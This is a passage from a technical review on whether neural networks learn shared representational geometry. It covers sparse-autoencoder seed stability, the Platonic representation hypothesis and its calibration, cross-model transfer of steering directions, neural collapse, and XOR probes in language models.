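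Gerasimov and colleagues also found that removing unstable entries harmed the model's predictions less than removing stable ones, even though they removed four times as many unstable entries to allow for how rarely these are active. Automatic descriptions of unstable entries mentioned substrings 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable ones. The stable entries more often stood for phrases, grammatical roles and broader groups of meanings. So SAEs are most unstable for surface details of text and less so for semantic dimensions.

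Several changes to training make SAEs more consistent across seeds. Paulo and Belrose found that longer training helped, and that an older design that penalizes total activity agreed more across seeds than one that keeps a fixed number of entries active. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled entries from many SAEs and used those that reappeared most often to start a new SAE. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations almost as well as a standard SAE. They also review methods that tie entries to typical data points or arrange the entries in a fixed order.

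A shared starting point would also produce consistency, so consistency alone does not show that an entry is real. Two matching vectors may also have different roles in the model. For the vision model DINOv2, *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) tests the similarity of two entries separately from the effect of removing them.

### A direct test for kindness

The evidence for stable relations among concepts is mostly indirect, because none of these studies followed a contrast such as kind–cruel across many seeds. Even the studies that compare patterns of similarity may not be comparing similarities between concepts. *Logic Before Language* (2026), for example, reports a correlation above 0.99 between three seeds, but the patterns it compares are of how similar a model's layers are to one another.

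A direct test, without an SAE, could compute a difference of means for kindness in each run, fit a rotation between the runs on unrelated text, and take the cosine between the rotated direction and its counterpart. Comparing this cosine with the one between directions from two separate samples of text within a run would separate real differences from sampling error. If directions from separate texts have a cosine of 0.90 within each run and 0.72 across runs, the underlying agreement across runs is about 0.72/0.90, or 0.80. Computing directions for 28 scales would also show whether the overlaps between scales are the same in every run, which requires no rotation.

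The PolyPythias models are available for such a test, but the largest has 410 million parameters. Repeated runs of larger models are rare because each run requires training the whole model again. Van der Wal and colleagues mention that another team trained ten versions of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model from different seeds but had not released them.

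## Whether different models learn the same dimensions

If models from different families agree on how kindness relates to softness, the agreement probably has a broader cause than a shared training recipe.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that neural networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they improve, even if they learn from different kinds of data. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of objects. Captions and photographs are like shadows of the same events, and a good enough model of either should recover the same relations among those events.

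Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect different models to learn similar representations. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one. Larger models are more likely to find the best representation, if there is one. And neural networks tend towards simple solutions, which rules out many of the complicated ones that would fit the data equally well.

They also prove a version of the hypothesis for models that learn to tell whether two observations occurred close together. For observations a and b, the ideal dot product between their vectors is, up to a constant,

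log [ P(a | b) / P(a) ]

The pointwise mutual information of a and b is positive when a is more common near b than elsewhere. If every event had exactly one caption and one photograph, captions and photographs would have the same co-occurrence probabilities, so a model trained on either would learn the same dot products. Real data don't meet this condition. Huh and colleagues themselves give the example that no photograph conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech".

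As evidence that models converge, "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" reports that among 78 vision models, those that performed well on a range of tasks had representations more similar to each other's than those that performed badly. Language models that predicted text better also agreed more with vision models about which Wikipedia items were similar, when the language models were given the captions and the vision models the images. Yet the highest agreement between language and vision was only about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the paper leaves open whether the rest was noise or a real difference.

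### Two ways to score agreement

Two models can have different numbers of coordinates, so researchers often compare how each model relates the same items to one another. *Centered kernel alignment* (CKA) starts with a table of dot products between every two items in each model, after subtracting the average vector. If K and K′ are the two tables, then

CKA = ⟨K, K′⟩ / ( ‖K‖ ‖K′‖ )

where ⟨K, K′⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. This is the cosine between the two tables, treated as long vectors. Rotating a model's space or changing its overall scale has no effect on the score.

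*Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap*, the measure behind the 0.16, is the share of an item's k nearest neighbours in one model that are also among its k nearest in the other, averaged over all items. It ignores how far away those neighbours are.

These measures can disagree completely. Suppose two models each place six words on a line:

| | kind | gentle | calm | quiet | cruel | brutal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
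| Model A | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 20 | 21 |
| Model B | 0 | 1 | 20 | 21 | 10 | 11 |

Every word has the same nearest neighbour in both models, so the overlap is 1 for k = 1. But model B puts "cruel" between "kind" and "calm". CKA, which in one dimension is the squared correlation, is only 0.25. A semantic dimension orders words that are far apart, so models that place the same near-synonyms together may still have different kind–cruel dimensions.

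### What survives calibration

Unrelated models can also score above zero. With n items, chance alone gives an average neighbour overlap of k/(n − 1), or about 0.01 for 10 neighbours among 1,024 items. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the corresponding average for CKA as

√(P P′) / (n − 1)

where P and P′ are the participation ratios of the two sets of activations, a measure of how many dimensions they occupy. With 1,024 items and a participation ratio of 100 in both models, the chance score is about 0.10. With a ratio of 400, it is 0.39. CKA can therefore rise with model size simply because larger models spread their activations over more dimensions.

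Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identified this problem and another one in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Deeper models have more pairs of layers to compare, so a high score is more likely to occur by chance.

Their remedy is to shuffle the items in one model, so that each caption goes with a random image, and recompute the score many times. If τ is the score that only about 5% of the shuffles exceed, the calibrated score is

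max [ (s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0 ]

where s is the original score. When the reported score is a maximum over layers, they take the same maximum after every shuffle, so that τ includes the luck of the search.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It lowered the correlation between linear CKA and the language models' capability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for a distance based on Procrustes rotations fell from 0.89 to 0.39, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. Models also matched on which items were neighbours, but not on how far apart those items were. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a narrower "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on local neighbourhoods.

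Shi and colleagues argue that the calibration may have removed a real trend. The shuffled maximum tends to come from the layers with the most dimensions, which may not be the layers that match best. For example, if the best real score rises from 0.50 in a small model to 0.55 in a large one, while τ rises from 0.30 to 0.45, the calibrated score falls from 0.29 to 0.18 even though the best match has improved.

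In their tests, calibration changed the correlation between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85 for LLaMA-1 and from 0.89 to −0.02 for BLOOMZ, but barely changed it for Pythia. When they fixed the layer in advance, calibrated CKA kept the direction of its trend in all four families. These results are a good reason to reopen the question, but they are weak evidence of global convergence because two of the families had only three sizes each.

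The trend in neighbour overlap is also somewhat uncertain. Huh and colleagues clipped extreme activation values before comparing models. Shi and colleagues found that without clipping, the trends for BLOOMZ at middle depth reversed, from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap.

### Coarse and fine agreement

In a collection of only 1,024 items, an item's nearest neighbours may not be very similar to it. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the collection to 15 million images and captions, and the overlap between a vision model's 10 nearest neighbours and a language model's fell from 0.135 to 0.008. A vision model might match a photograph of a car with cars in the same pose, while a language model might match its caption with others about the same make. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two models share broad categories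 but organise the items within each category differently.

Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the fall in overlap to the change of scale, since the ten nearest neighbours among millions are much closer than the ten nearest among a thousand. The overlap is roughly stable if the number of neighbours compared grows in proportion to the collection, but this supports the view that the agreement is coarse.

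They also compared four pairs of Pythia language models that differed only in random seed, and found that doubling the collection reduced the overlap by less than 1%, compared with about a third for a typical vision–language pair. Language models trained on the same text can therefore agree on fine distinctions that language and vision models do not share. The low scores in the Platonic debate are little evidence of how well two language models agree.

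### The Jacobian lens

Murphy and Brostow compared language models from different families directly. They used the *Jacobian lens*, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). For each word, the lens finds the direction at a given layer that most promotes that word.

A *Jacobian* is a table of rates of change. Here, it gives the change in each coordinate of the final hidden state for a small change in each coordinate at the chosen layer. The method adds up the effects on the current position and all later ones, then averages over many positions and passages. If J is the resulting matrix and u the word's unembedding vector, the word's direction is

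v = Jᵀu

For example, let "kind" have the unembedding vector (1, 0), so only the first coordinate of the final state affects its score. Suppose adding one unit to the first coordinate at a middle layer raises the final first coordinate by 0.5, while adding one unit to the second raises it by 2. Then v is (0.5, 2). The most effective push toward "kind" at the middle layer is mostly along the second coordinate, even though the second coordinate of the final state has no effect on the word's score.

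This is an approximation, because the rates for small changes may not predict the effects of a large push. Murphy and Brostow tested the approximation by steering 19 models with their own vectors at a middle layer. In 18 of the models, the chosen word became the top prediction for 92% to 100% of the words tested.

### Agreement across five families

The team computed these vectors for 1,456 common English words in 23 models with 160 million to 32 billion parameters, from the Pythia, Qwen3, OLMo-2, Llama-3 and Gemma-3 families. For each of the 207 pairs of models from different families, they calculated the CKA between the two models' tables of cosines among the word vectors.

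| Word vectors compared | Average CKA |
|---|---|
| First layer | 0.50 |
| Late layers | 0.78 |
| Late layers, after removing corpus statistics | 0.72 |
| Unembedding vectors alone | 0.64 |
| Late layers, with the layers' weights replaced by random ones | 0.57 |
| Late layers, with words shuffled | 0.002 |

The problems Gröger and colleagues identified probably don't explain these scores. Murphy and Brostow used a version of CKA corrected to average zero for unrelated models, and they compared models at fixed relative depths rather than searching for the best pair of layers. The near-zero score for shuffled words confirms that the correction worked.

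The unembedding vectors are a stricter baseline. They already agree well between families, and a transformer's residual connections pass them back through every layer, even an untrained one, so the score is still 0.57 when the layers have random weights. But the trained layers also contribute agreement. After the team removed the part of each late-layer table that the unembedding vectors could predict, the remainders had a CKA of 0.54.

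To test whether the agreement came from word statistics, the researchers removed the similarities predicted by co-occurrence in 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text and by GloVe, an older set of word vectors built from co-occurrence counts. CKA fell only from 0.78 to 0.72, so simple word association explains little of the agreement. Overlapping training data may still explain much of it, because language models learn much more from text than which words appear near each other, and this control does not remove that additional information.

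Agreement between models rose with size up to about a billion parameters and then levelled off. It was lower between Gemma-3 models and the other families, at 0.66 to 0.71. The sample was 64% nouns and only 10% adjectives, so these results mostly measure agreement on words for things, and much less on contrasts such as kind–cruel.

### Carrying a direction from one model to another

If two models arrange words similarly, a rotation should map a direction in one to the corresponding direction in the other. For each of 56 ordered pairs of models, Murphy and Brostow fitted a Procrustes rotation on 6,000 words and tested it on 300 other words that shared no stems with those. In each test, they rotated a word's vector from the first model into the second model's coordinates and used it to steer the second model.

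In late layers, the rotated vector made the intended word the top prediction in 97% to 99% of tests, depending on model size. A stricter test is whether it has the same side effects on other words as the receiving model's own vector. For each of the 300 words, the team recorded how the rotated vector changed the probabilities of 2,499 others and subtracted the average effects. They then calculated the rank correlation between these changes and those caused by the receiving model's own vector for the same word.

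| Map between models | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Rotation after whitening each model | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Best linear map | 0.85 | 0.78 |

A rotation fitted to wrongly paired words gave a correlation of zero or below. The best linear map, which can also stretch and skew the space, did only modestly better than a rotation fitted to the correct pairs. Most of that improvement came from accounting for differences in how much each model varies along its own axes, since whitening the models first almost closed the gap.

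These correlations show that the rotated vector is close to the receiving model's own vector, but not that steering has the same side effects in the two models, because the receiving model's later layers produce the response whichever vector is used. When Murphy and Brostow steered each model with its own vectors and compared the responses between families, the average correlation was only 0.44 to 0.51. A researcher can therefore take a direction for kindness from another model, but would still need to check how much it also raises softness in the new one.

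The test closest to kind–cruel used directions for seven character traits in four instruction-tuned models. The team computed each direction as a difference of means between replies, then mapped it into another model using a rotation fitted on individual words, excluding words related to the traits. Every trait they could test shifted as intended, and the transferred directions had on average 57% of the effect of the receiving model's own directions. McCann's study of different seeds did not include such a test. The transfer result is the best evidence here that model families share semantic dimensions, though seven traits are few and the 95% interval runs from 38% to 78%.

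Other researchers have used different kinds of map to move steering vectors between models. According to Murphy and Brostow, *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) used least squares, and *Atlas-Alignment* (2026) used an orthogonal map based on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Success with a general linear map is weaker evidence of shared geometry than success with a rotation, because a general linear map can change the angles between dimensions. Comparisons based on SAE dictionaries are also harder to interpret, because dictionaries trained on the same model differ from one another.

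Successful transfer also doesn't prove that two models represent everything alike. Koepke and colleagues point to earlier studies in which networks with misaligned representations still worked together. The side-effect test partly addresses this objection because it compares thousands of responses per steered word, not just whether the intended word appears.

### Models that never learned from text

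The same approach works to some extent on models that process images. Murphy and Brostow took the difference between the vectors for "elephant" and "dog" in a language model trained only on text, rotated it, and added it to part of the image representation inside Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about pictures. Qwen3-VL then identified the dog in the photograph as an elephant. When the picture contained two dogs side by side and they altered the representation of only one half, the model labeled only that half with the new object in 92% of tests across several pairs of objects.

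Qwen3-VL had learned from paired images and text, so the team also tested 19 image classifiers trained only on photographs and category numbers. A rotated word vector raised the score of the matching category in all 437 pairings of a classifier with a language model. The average increase was 3.1 nats relative to other categories, which multiplies the odds by about 20. This was 23% of the 13.5-nat increase produced by the classifiers' own vectors. The corresponding figure for transfer from classifier to language model was 20%.

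About two-thirds of the increase also went to closely related categories, much as a vector for one dog breed might promote other breeds. The results fit Koepke's finding that language and vision share broad categories more than fine distinctions.

The classifiers had not seen text, but people had chosen their categories. This matters because the result was weaker for DINOv2 and DINOv3, which learn from images without category labels. Their activations agreed with those of language models, but when Murphy and Brostow trained a linear classifier on top of the DINO models and applied the Jacobian lens, the agreement was lower than for networks with random weights in their layers (a neighbour overlap of 0.140 against 0.174). They conclude that the method seems to produce meaningful categories or words only when the model is trained end to end.

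They also note that the Jacobian lens averages over contexts and that their main tests cover base models and single-token words. A contrast that depends heavily on context, such as honest–dishonest, could transfer less well.

### Why different models agree

The most ambitious explanation for the agreement between models is that they all learn about the same world. The image results support this, but only for broad categories, since photographs and text have little in common except what they show or describe. However, image labels may introduce human concepts into models that were never trained on text. Two language models could also agree because people write about the world in similar ways, even when they are wrong about it.

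Overlapping training data is a simpler explanation for the much closer agreement between language models. Developers draw on many of the same web pages, books and code repositories, so five model families are not five independent samples of language. Two models that have memorised the same encyclopaedia article may relate its concepts similarly, and a table of neighbouring words would not show why.

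Similar architecture probably contributes less. Murphy and Brostow tested video classifiers that included five transformers and a convolutional network, which lacks attention and the usual transformer normalisation. A single rotation mapped held-out actions from one model to another about as well as the best linear map did. The match between the convolutional network and the transformers was at least as close as the match among the transformers. All the models had learned the same action labels, so the experiment tests the effect of changing the architecture but not the data.

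Training methods can also affect whether models learn the same geometry. Shi and colleagues studied a simple network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. Without weight decay, runs from different random starting points disagreed on distances in every test, including 500 pairs trained with effectively infinite data. With weight decay, they agreed reliably when trained on at least 4,096 examples. The reconstruction loss permits many stretched versions of the same solution, and weight decay selects one. Language models commonly use weight decay, so some of their shared geometry could come from shared training habits. But these networks were linear, and the effect may be smaller in a transformer.

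The measure can also create or hide agreement. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that some apparent convergence may come from spurious correlations. The shuffled-word tests make that unlikely for the language models, but they can't show why the models agree. The choice of test items matters too, because, as *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out, a set of representations depends on both the model and its input data. For example, two models may agree about animals and furniture but not about honesty and loyalty.

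Overlaps between unrelated concepts could help to distinguish these explanations. Because of superposition, some unrelated features must overlap slightly. There is no obvious reason why learning about the same world would make the same unrelated pairs overlap in two model families, but sharing tokens, documents or training methods might. Murphy and Brostow's scores combine related and unrelated words, so they don't show whether the families share these overlaps. One could test this by selecting pairs that people judge unrelated and that seldom occur together, then checking whether their cosines still correlate between families.

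### An experiment that would separate the causes

Comparing existing model families can't answer this question, because their data, architecture and training methods all vary at once, and each varies only partly. A better experiment would use two collections of text that cover the same subjects but share no documents or quoted passages. Researchers would train a transformer and a recurrent network on each collection, with several random seeds for each combination. They would then build directions for the same set of semantic dimensions in every model, measure the angles between those directions within each model, and compare the angles across models.

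If shared documents cause the agreement, models trained on different collections should agree much less, even if they have the same architecture. If architecture causes it, the transformer and the recurrent network should agree less, even when trained on the same text. Comparing models that differ only in random seed would show how much disagreement to expect without either change.

Models trained on separate collections of text might still agree, either because the texts describe the same world or because their writers share habits of description. To test which, researchers could edit one collection so that soft objects and gentle voices usually accompany cruel acts, while leaving its factual content about other subjects unchanged. If the angle between the soft–hard and kind–cruel dimensions changes to match, the overlap comes from associations in the text. Photographs could provide a further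 check, but only with models trained without human categories and a measure that works on such models.

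## What happens to distinctions the training target ignores

In ordinary text, it is hard to be sure that a difference between two contexts is useless for prediction. Image classifiers avoid this problem because a researcher chooses the labels and so knows which differences don't affect them. If airplanes and dogs have the same label, the loss does not reward the network for telling them apart.

### Neural collapse

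Classifiers tend to discard such differences when training continues long after they have stopped making mistakes on the training images. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, named this process *neural collapse*. In the last layer before the scores, the vectors for all examples with one label converge on their average, and the averages for different labels become equally long and equally far apart. Each label's output vector, the counterpart of a token's unembedding vector, lines up with the average for that label. The network then in effect picks the label whose average is nearest to the example's vector.

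With K labels, the cosine between any two of these averages, measured from their common centre, is −1/(K − 1). This is −0.5 for three labels (an angle of 120 degrees) and −0.11 for ten. Full collapse therefore removes any sign that some labels are more alike than others, as well as the differences between examples with the same label. *Structure Before Collapse* (Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis, 2026) gives the example of images of cars, which end up as far from images of trucks as from images of dogs.

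A classifier can have a low error without collapsing. Suppose the output vectors for two labels are (1, 0) and (−1, 0). If an image of an airplane and an image of a dog share a label and have final vectors (5, 1) and (5, −1), they get the same scores and the same loss, even though the second coordinate still distinguishes them.

Keeping that record can raise the loss when normalisation or weight decay limits how long the vectors can be, because anything stored in the second coordinate uses up some of the available length. For example, the vector (5, 1) has a length of about 5.1. If the network turned it to point along the first coordinate without changing its length, its score for the correct label would rise from 5 to about 5.1, and the loss would fall slightly.

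Proofs of neural collapse usually treat each example's final vector as a variable that can take any value. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) object in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* that this ignores the input images. A real network has to compute the vectors for airplanes and dogs from very different pixels, and the proofs can't show whether it removes all trace of that difference.

Collapse on the training images may also fail to carry over to new ones. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran, 2022) reports that it did not carry over for ResNet-18, a standard image network, and that in several settings more collapse in training went with worse results on new data. Yang and colleagues cite another study that did find collapse on test images, so this point is unsettled.

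### Finer classes under coarse labels

Yang and colleagues tested which distinctions a network keeps when its training labels omit them. They merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 photographs into five pairs with little regard to meaning: airplane with dog, automobile with frog, bird with horse, cat with ship, and deer with truck. They then trained ResNet-18 on the five coarse labels until it made no mistakes on the training set.

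By the usual measures, the network collapsed into five clusters, but each cluster contained two smaller ones that matched the original classes. These measures don't detect the smaller clusters because they compare the spread within a label with the distance between labels. Suppose the centres of two labels are 10 units apart, airplanes and dogs share a label and are 0.1 apart, and the images of each scatter by 0.01. The airplane–dog cluster looks like a single point next to a distance of 10. But the gap inside it is ten times the scatter, so a probe could separate the two classes almost perfectly.

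To measure how much information remained, the team tried to recover the ten classes without using the original training labels. For each coarse label, they reduced the vectors to two dimensions and used a standard clustering algorithm to split them into two groups. They then trained a linear classifier on the full vectors, using the resulting ten groups as labels, and tested it on new photographs. Because the groups had no names, the team tried every way of matching them to the classes and kept the best. The classifier was right more than 93% of the time, about as often as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels. Guessing between the two classes under the correct coarse label would be right about half the time.

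Early in training, the vectors formed ten clusters, one for each original class. The five coarse classes appeared later, as the vectors for airplanes, for example, moved toward those for dogs. The ten clusters were still visible after 1,000 passes through the data. In the reverse experiment, the team split each class at random into two labels, giving the network 20 labels for ten real kinds of object. The vectors again formed ten clusters first, and a weaker ten-class pattern remained after the network had learned the 20 labels.

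A network is also more likely to keep classes with the same label distinct if they look different. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes grouped into 20 natural categories, and the team trained a network on the categories alone. In one vehicle category, the network mixed bicycles with motorcycles but kept both separate from buses, pickup trucks and trains. It also mixed crabs with lobsters. When the team instead grouped the 100 classes at random, the classes within each group were much easier to tell apart.

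Yang and colleagues found this leftover structure in ResNet and DenseNet but not in VGG, an older design, and its strength varied with the learning rate and weight decay. They also proved that it can arise in a small network trained on four clusters of points with two labels. The network's units came to respond more to the centres of the clusters than to the noise in individual points, so clusters with the same label stayed apart. The proof covers only a simplified network and loss.

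### Words with the same role

*Feature Collapse* (Laurent, von Brecht and Bresson, 2023) studied what training does to words that are interchangeable for the task. Unlike images of an airplane and a dog, whose pixels already differ before training, words start with only random vectors, so nothing makes "potato" closer to "lettuce" than to "cheese".

Their artificial language had 1,200 words, with 400 in each of three concepts: vegetables, dairy and meat. Each of the 1,000 sentence categories was a fixed sequence of 15 concepts, and its sentences were made by replacing each concept with a random word from it. To identify a sentence's category, a network had to distinguish vegetables from dairy and meat, but not one vegetable from another. Training used only five sentences per category.

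When all words in a concept were equally common, a small network with no nonlinear step gave them nearly identical vectors. The vectors for the three concepts formed an equilateral triangle, and the network classified every new sentence correctly. This grouping of vectors is called *feature collapse*. It applies to parts of examples that do the same job, unlike neural collapse, which groups whole examples with the same label.

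The result changed when the team made a few words very common and most words rare, as in natural text. The second word in each concept was half as common as the first, the third was a third as common, and so on, so the most common vegetable would appear about 3,800 times in the small training set and the rarest about ten times. The vectors for vegetables still pointed in one direction, but those for common words were much longer. The later weights then depended on which words happened to fill each place in the five training sentences, and accuracy on new sentences fell to 45%. Adding LayerNorm, which gives every word vector the same length, restored both the collapse and the 100% accuracy. Without LayerNorm, training on 500 sentences per category also restored the accuracy, though the vectors still differed in length.

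Merging interchangeable words can therefore help a network even though the training loss doesn't require it, because what the network learns from a sentence about potatoes then applies to one about leeks. The proofs by Laurent and colleagues depend on unlimited data and perfectly symmetrical concepts. Few words in a natural language are that interchangeable. People write different things about potatoes and leeks, for example.

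### Ignored features before and after training

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, measured how easily a linear probe could decode a feature that the training target ignored, both before and after training. They generated images in which shape, texture and colour varied independently, trained two kinds of image network to identify one of these features, and fitted probes for the other two.

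Even with random weights, the upper layers held a good deal of information. Colour was the easiest feature to read, followed by shape and then texture. A probe on one layer of an untrained AlexNet, an early image network, identified colour perfectly. In a second set of images, showing large letters made of copies of a smaller letter, the probe identified the large letter and the small letter each more than 60% of the time, compared with 4.3% by chance.

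Training made the target feature easier for probes to decode, unless it was already perfectly decodable, and made the ignored features harder to decode. Probes still did better than chance on them. In AlexNet, the ignored features became less decodable with each layer toward the output. Being able to decode an ignored feature after training is therefore poor evidence that the network learned it, because the feature may have been easier to decode before training.

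A feature can also become harder to read from a network when it is relevant but redundant. When colour and shape both predicted the label perfectly, the networks favoured colour, and shape became harder to read from some layers than before training. When shape and texture both predicted it perfectly, the networks favoured shape. In each pair, the networks favoured the feature that was easier to read from an untrained network.

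A network can even favor an easy clue over a more accurate one. In a separate experiment, a small network received strings of zeros and ones that contained two clues to the label. A single linear layer could read the easy clue, but reading the hard one required a nonlinear combination of inputs. The network relied more on the easy clue even when it was right only 80% of the time and the hard clue was right 90% of the time.

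Easy features also led to more consistent representations across training runs. Hermann and Lampinen measured how differently each network represented every pair of images, then correlated these differences between runs. The average correlation was 0.62 between networks trained on shape and 0.41 between networks trained on texture, the hardest of the three features. It was also 0.62 between two untrained networks. The small networks trained on strings were likewise more consistent for the easy clue than for the hard one.

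One reason is that networks can compute the same nonlinear feature from different intermediate features. For example, to compute whether exactly one of *a* and *b* is true, one network could compute "a or b" and subtract "a and b". Its hidden layer would give "only a" and "only b" the same vector, but "neither" and "both" different ones. Another network could add "a without b" and "b without a". Its hidden layer would give "neither" and "both" the same vector, but "only a" and "only b" different ones. The two networks give the same answers but differ in which inputs their hidden layers represent alike. A feature that is already linear in the input leaves less room for such differences.

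If the same holds for language, models trained from different seeds should represent contrasts that are visible in vocabulary more consistently than contrasts such as honesty, which depend on how a statement relates to the rest of a story. The seed experiments on language models have not tested this.

### Collapse in language models

Next-token prediction is also a kind of classification, in which every token in the vocabulary is a label. Wu and Papyan (2024), in *Linguistic Collapse*, point out that it meets none of the usual conditions for neural collapse. The labels outnumber the coordinates, some tokens are far more common than others, the same context can be followed by different tokens, and training stops well before the loss approaches zero.

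They measured collapse in 230 models with 3.4 million to 205 million parameters, trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The stories used 29,233 different tokens. Complete collapse was impossible because even the widest models had only 1,024 coordinates, enough for at most 1,025 equally separated points.

The models showed this pattern only in part. In larger models and with longer training, contexts followed by the same token came closer together, relative to the distance between tokens. Stronger weight decay increased the effect, which is consistent with the argument about vector length. The average overlap between different tokens fell to about 0.001, but the overlaps became more uneven as the models grew. Some pairs of tokens therefore remained much more alike than others, and the relations between labels persisted.

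Models with more collapse predicted new stories better. Model size explained part of this, but a weak relationship remained among 21 copies of one model trained with the data in different orders. Among these copies, how far contexts converged accounted for 19% of the variance in loss on new text, which was barely statistically significant.

In language, complete collapse would also be a mistake. More than half of the sequences in TinyStories begin with "Once upon a time", and about three-quarters of those continue with a comma. This context therefore belongs to the group for the comma and to the groups for several other tokens, and its vector can't be at the centre of them all. The model needs to represent the whole distribution of next tokens. According to Zhao and colleagues, earlier theory predicts that contexts whose distributions overlap will have similar vectors, so the vectors should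 still reflect how the contexts are related.

Long contexts are different because almost every passage of a few hundred words is unique, so it has exactly one next token in the training data, like a photograph with one label. If a model could fit all these tokens perfectly, neural collapse might remove the relations between them. Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers on artificial languages to find out how far this happens.

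In the simplest language, each input had an identification number, a shade such as dark red and a form such as small circle. The answer was one of eight labels, such as "red circle" or "blue star". The loss treats these labels as unrelated tokens, so it does not reward placing "red circle" nearer to "red square" than to "blue star". After 30 passes through the data, the models had nevertheless arranged the inputs by how many attributes they shared. In some models, the correlation with this ideal pattern was close to 1. By 10,000 passes, the pattern had weakened and the distances between the eight labels had become more equal.

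The same rise and fall occurred in a language where the categories of subject and verb determined the object, and in one where the answer depended on a tree-like grammar. In the grammar experiment, models with 8 or 16 coordinates kept more of the early pattern than wider models did. The 16 labels need 15 coordinates to be equally far apart, so having too few coordinates could explain the result for 8 but not for 16. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the difficulty of learning the grammar may have made the final collapse slower or less likely.

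They also reproduced the effect in a model that only adds word vectors and scales the sum to length one. Without this normalisation, the model kept the arrangement by shared attributes instead of collapsing. In experiments by Laurent and colleagues, normalisation similarly completed the merging of interchangeable words.

Large language models are trained on most of their text only once or a few times, so they are probably closer to the early phase of these experiments than to the late one. This is an extrapolation, and Zhao and colleagues leave the question open. Their models predicted only the last token of each input, while a large language model predicts every token, and many short contexts recur in its training text. In their models, the attributes often remained visible in earlier layers even when collapse was strongest near the output. This makes leftover structure more likely in the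 middle layers, where researchers usually look for semantic dimensions.

Colour would still be readable even after complete collapse into eight labels. If eight points are equally far apart in seven dimensions, a linear probe can separate any group of them from the rest. It can separate the red labels from the blue ones, but it can just as easily separate "red circle" and "blue star" from the other six, an arbitrary grouping that no one designed the network to represent.

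### Combinations that nothing seems to use

The best-known case of this kind is *exclusive or* (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two statements is true. If each statement is coded as 1 when true and 0 when false, the four possible pairs of values are the corners of a square, and XOR has the same value at diagonally opposite corners.

No straight line can separate the two diagonals. A linear probe that did so would need weights w₁ and w₂ and a threshold t with

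w₁ > t and w₂ > t, but 0 < t and w₁ + w₂ < t

The first two conditions give w₁ + w₂ > 2t, and the last two give w₁ + w₂ < 2t, so the conditions contradict each other. A line can put at most three of the four corners on the correct side, which gives an accuracy of 75% when all four cases are equally common.

A third coordinate, c, solves the problem. It is 1 when both statements are true and 0 otherwise. A neural network can compute c by adding a and b, subtracting 1 and replacing negative results with zero.

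| a | b | c (both true) | a + b − 2c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The last column, XOR, is a linear function of the three coordinates. If a probe can read XOR from a model's activations, the model must have combined the two features nonlinearly somewhere.

In 2024, Samuel Marks tested whether language models do this for pairs of features whose XOR has no obvious use, and expected that they would not. He used 1,500 statements that a city is in a certain country, along with the negation of each. He put "Alice:" in front of half of the statements and "Bob:" in front of the rest, and gave each negation the same name as its original. He then trained linear probes on the residual stream of Llama 2 13B at the full stop that ended each statement.

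The probes could detect whether the name was Alice, whether the statement contained "not", and whether it was true. They could also detect the XORs of these features with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy on held-out statements. One XOR was whether a statement contained "Alice" or "not" but not both, which has no evident value for predicting text. Marks got similar results for another arbitrary pair, whether a text contained the word "true" and whether it contained "banana".

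The probe has 5,120 coordinates and only about 2,400 training statements, so only the held-out results count as evidence. A statement and its negation could be split between the training and held-out sets, but this can't explain the result for the XOR of "Alice" and "not". A statement and its negation have the same name but differ in "not", so their XOR labels are opposite. A probe that had memorised the label for a city from the training statement would get the held-out one wrong.

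One of the combinations, the XOR of "the statement is true" and "the statement contains *not*", holds exactly when the city is in the named country. That fact is useful for a model to represent, so this XOR is not an example of an unused distinction.

### Useful computation or by-product

Researchers have offered two kinds of explanation for the unused XORs. One is that models compute many combinations in advance because later layers might use them. An early layer has no information about which question a text will raise, so having many combinations ready might help, even if most go unused. Negation makes this somewhat plausible, since "not" reverses the truth of what follows.

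The other explanation is that XORs become readable as a by-product of other computation. Let h₀₀, h₁₀, h₀₁ and h₁₁ be the average activations in the four cases, with the first number for a and the second for b. Their interaction is

i = h₁₁ − h₁₀ − h₀₁ + h₀₀

If a shifts the activation by the same amount whether or not b is true, i is zero and the four averages are the corners of a parallelogram. No linear probe can then separate one pair of opposite corners from the other. But if the shift depends even slightly on b, and i points out of the plane of the other three averages, the four points form a tetrahedron. A linear probe can then split them into any two groups, including the two defined by a XOR b.

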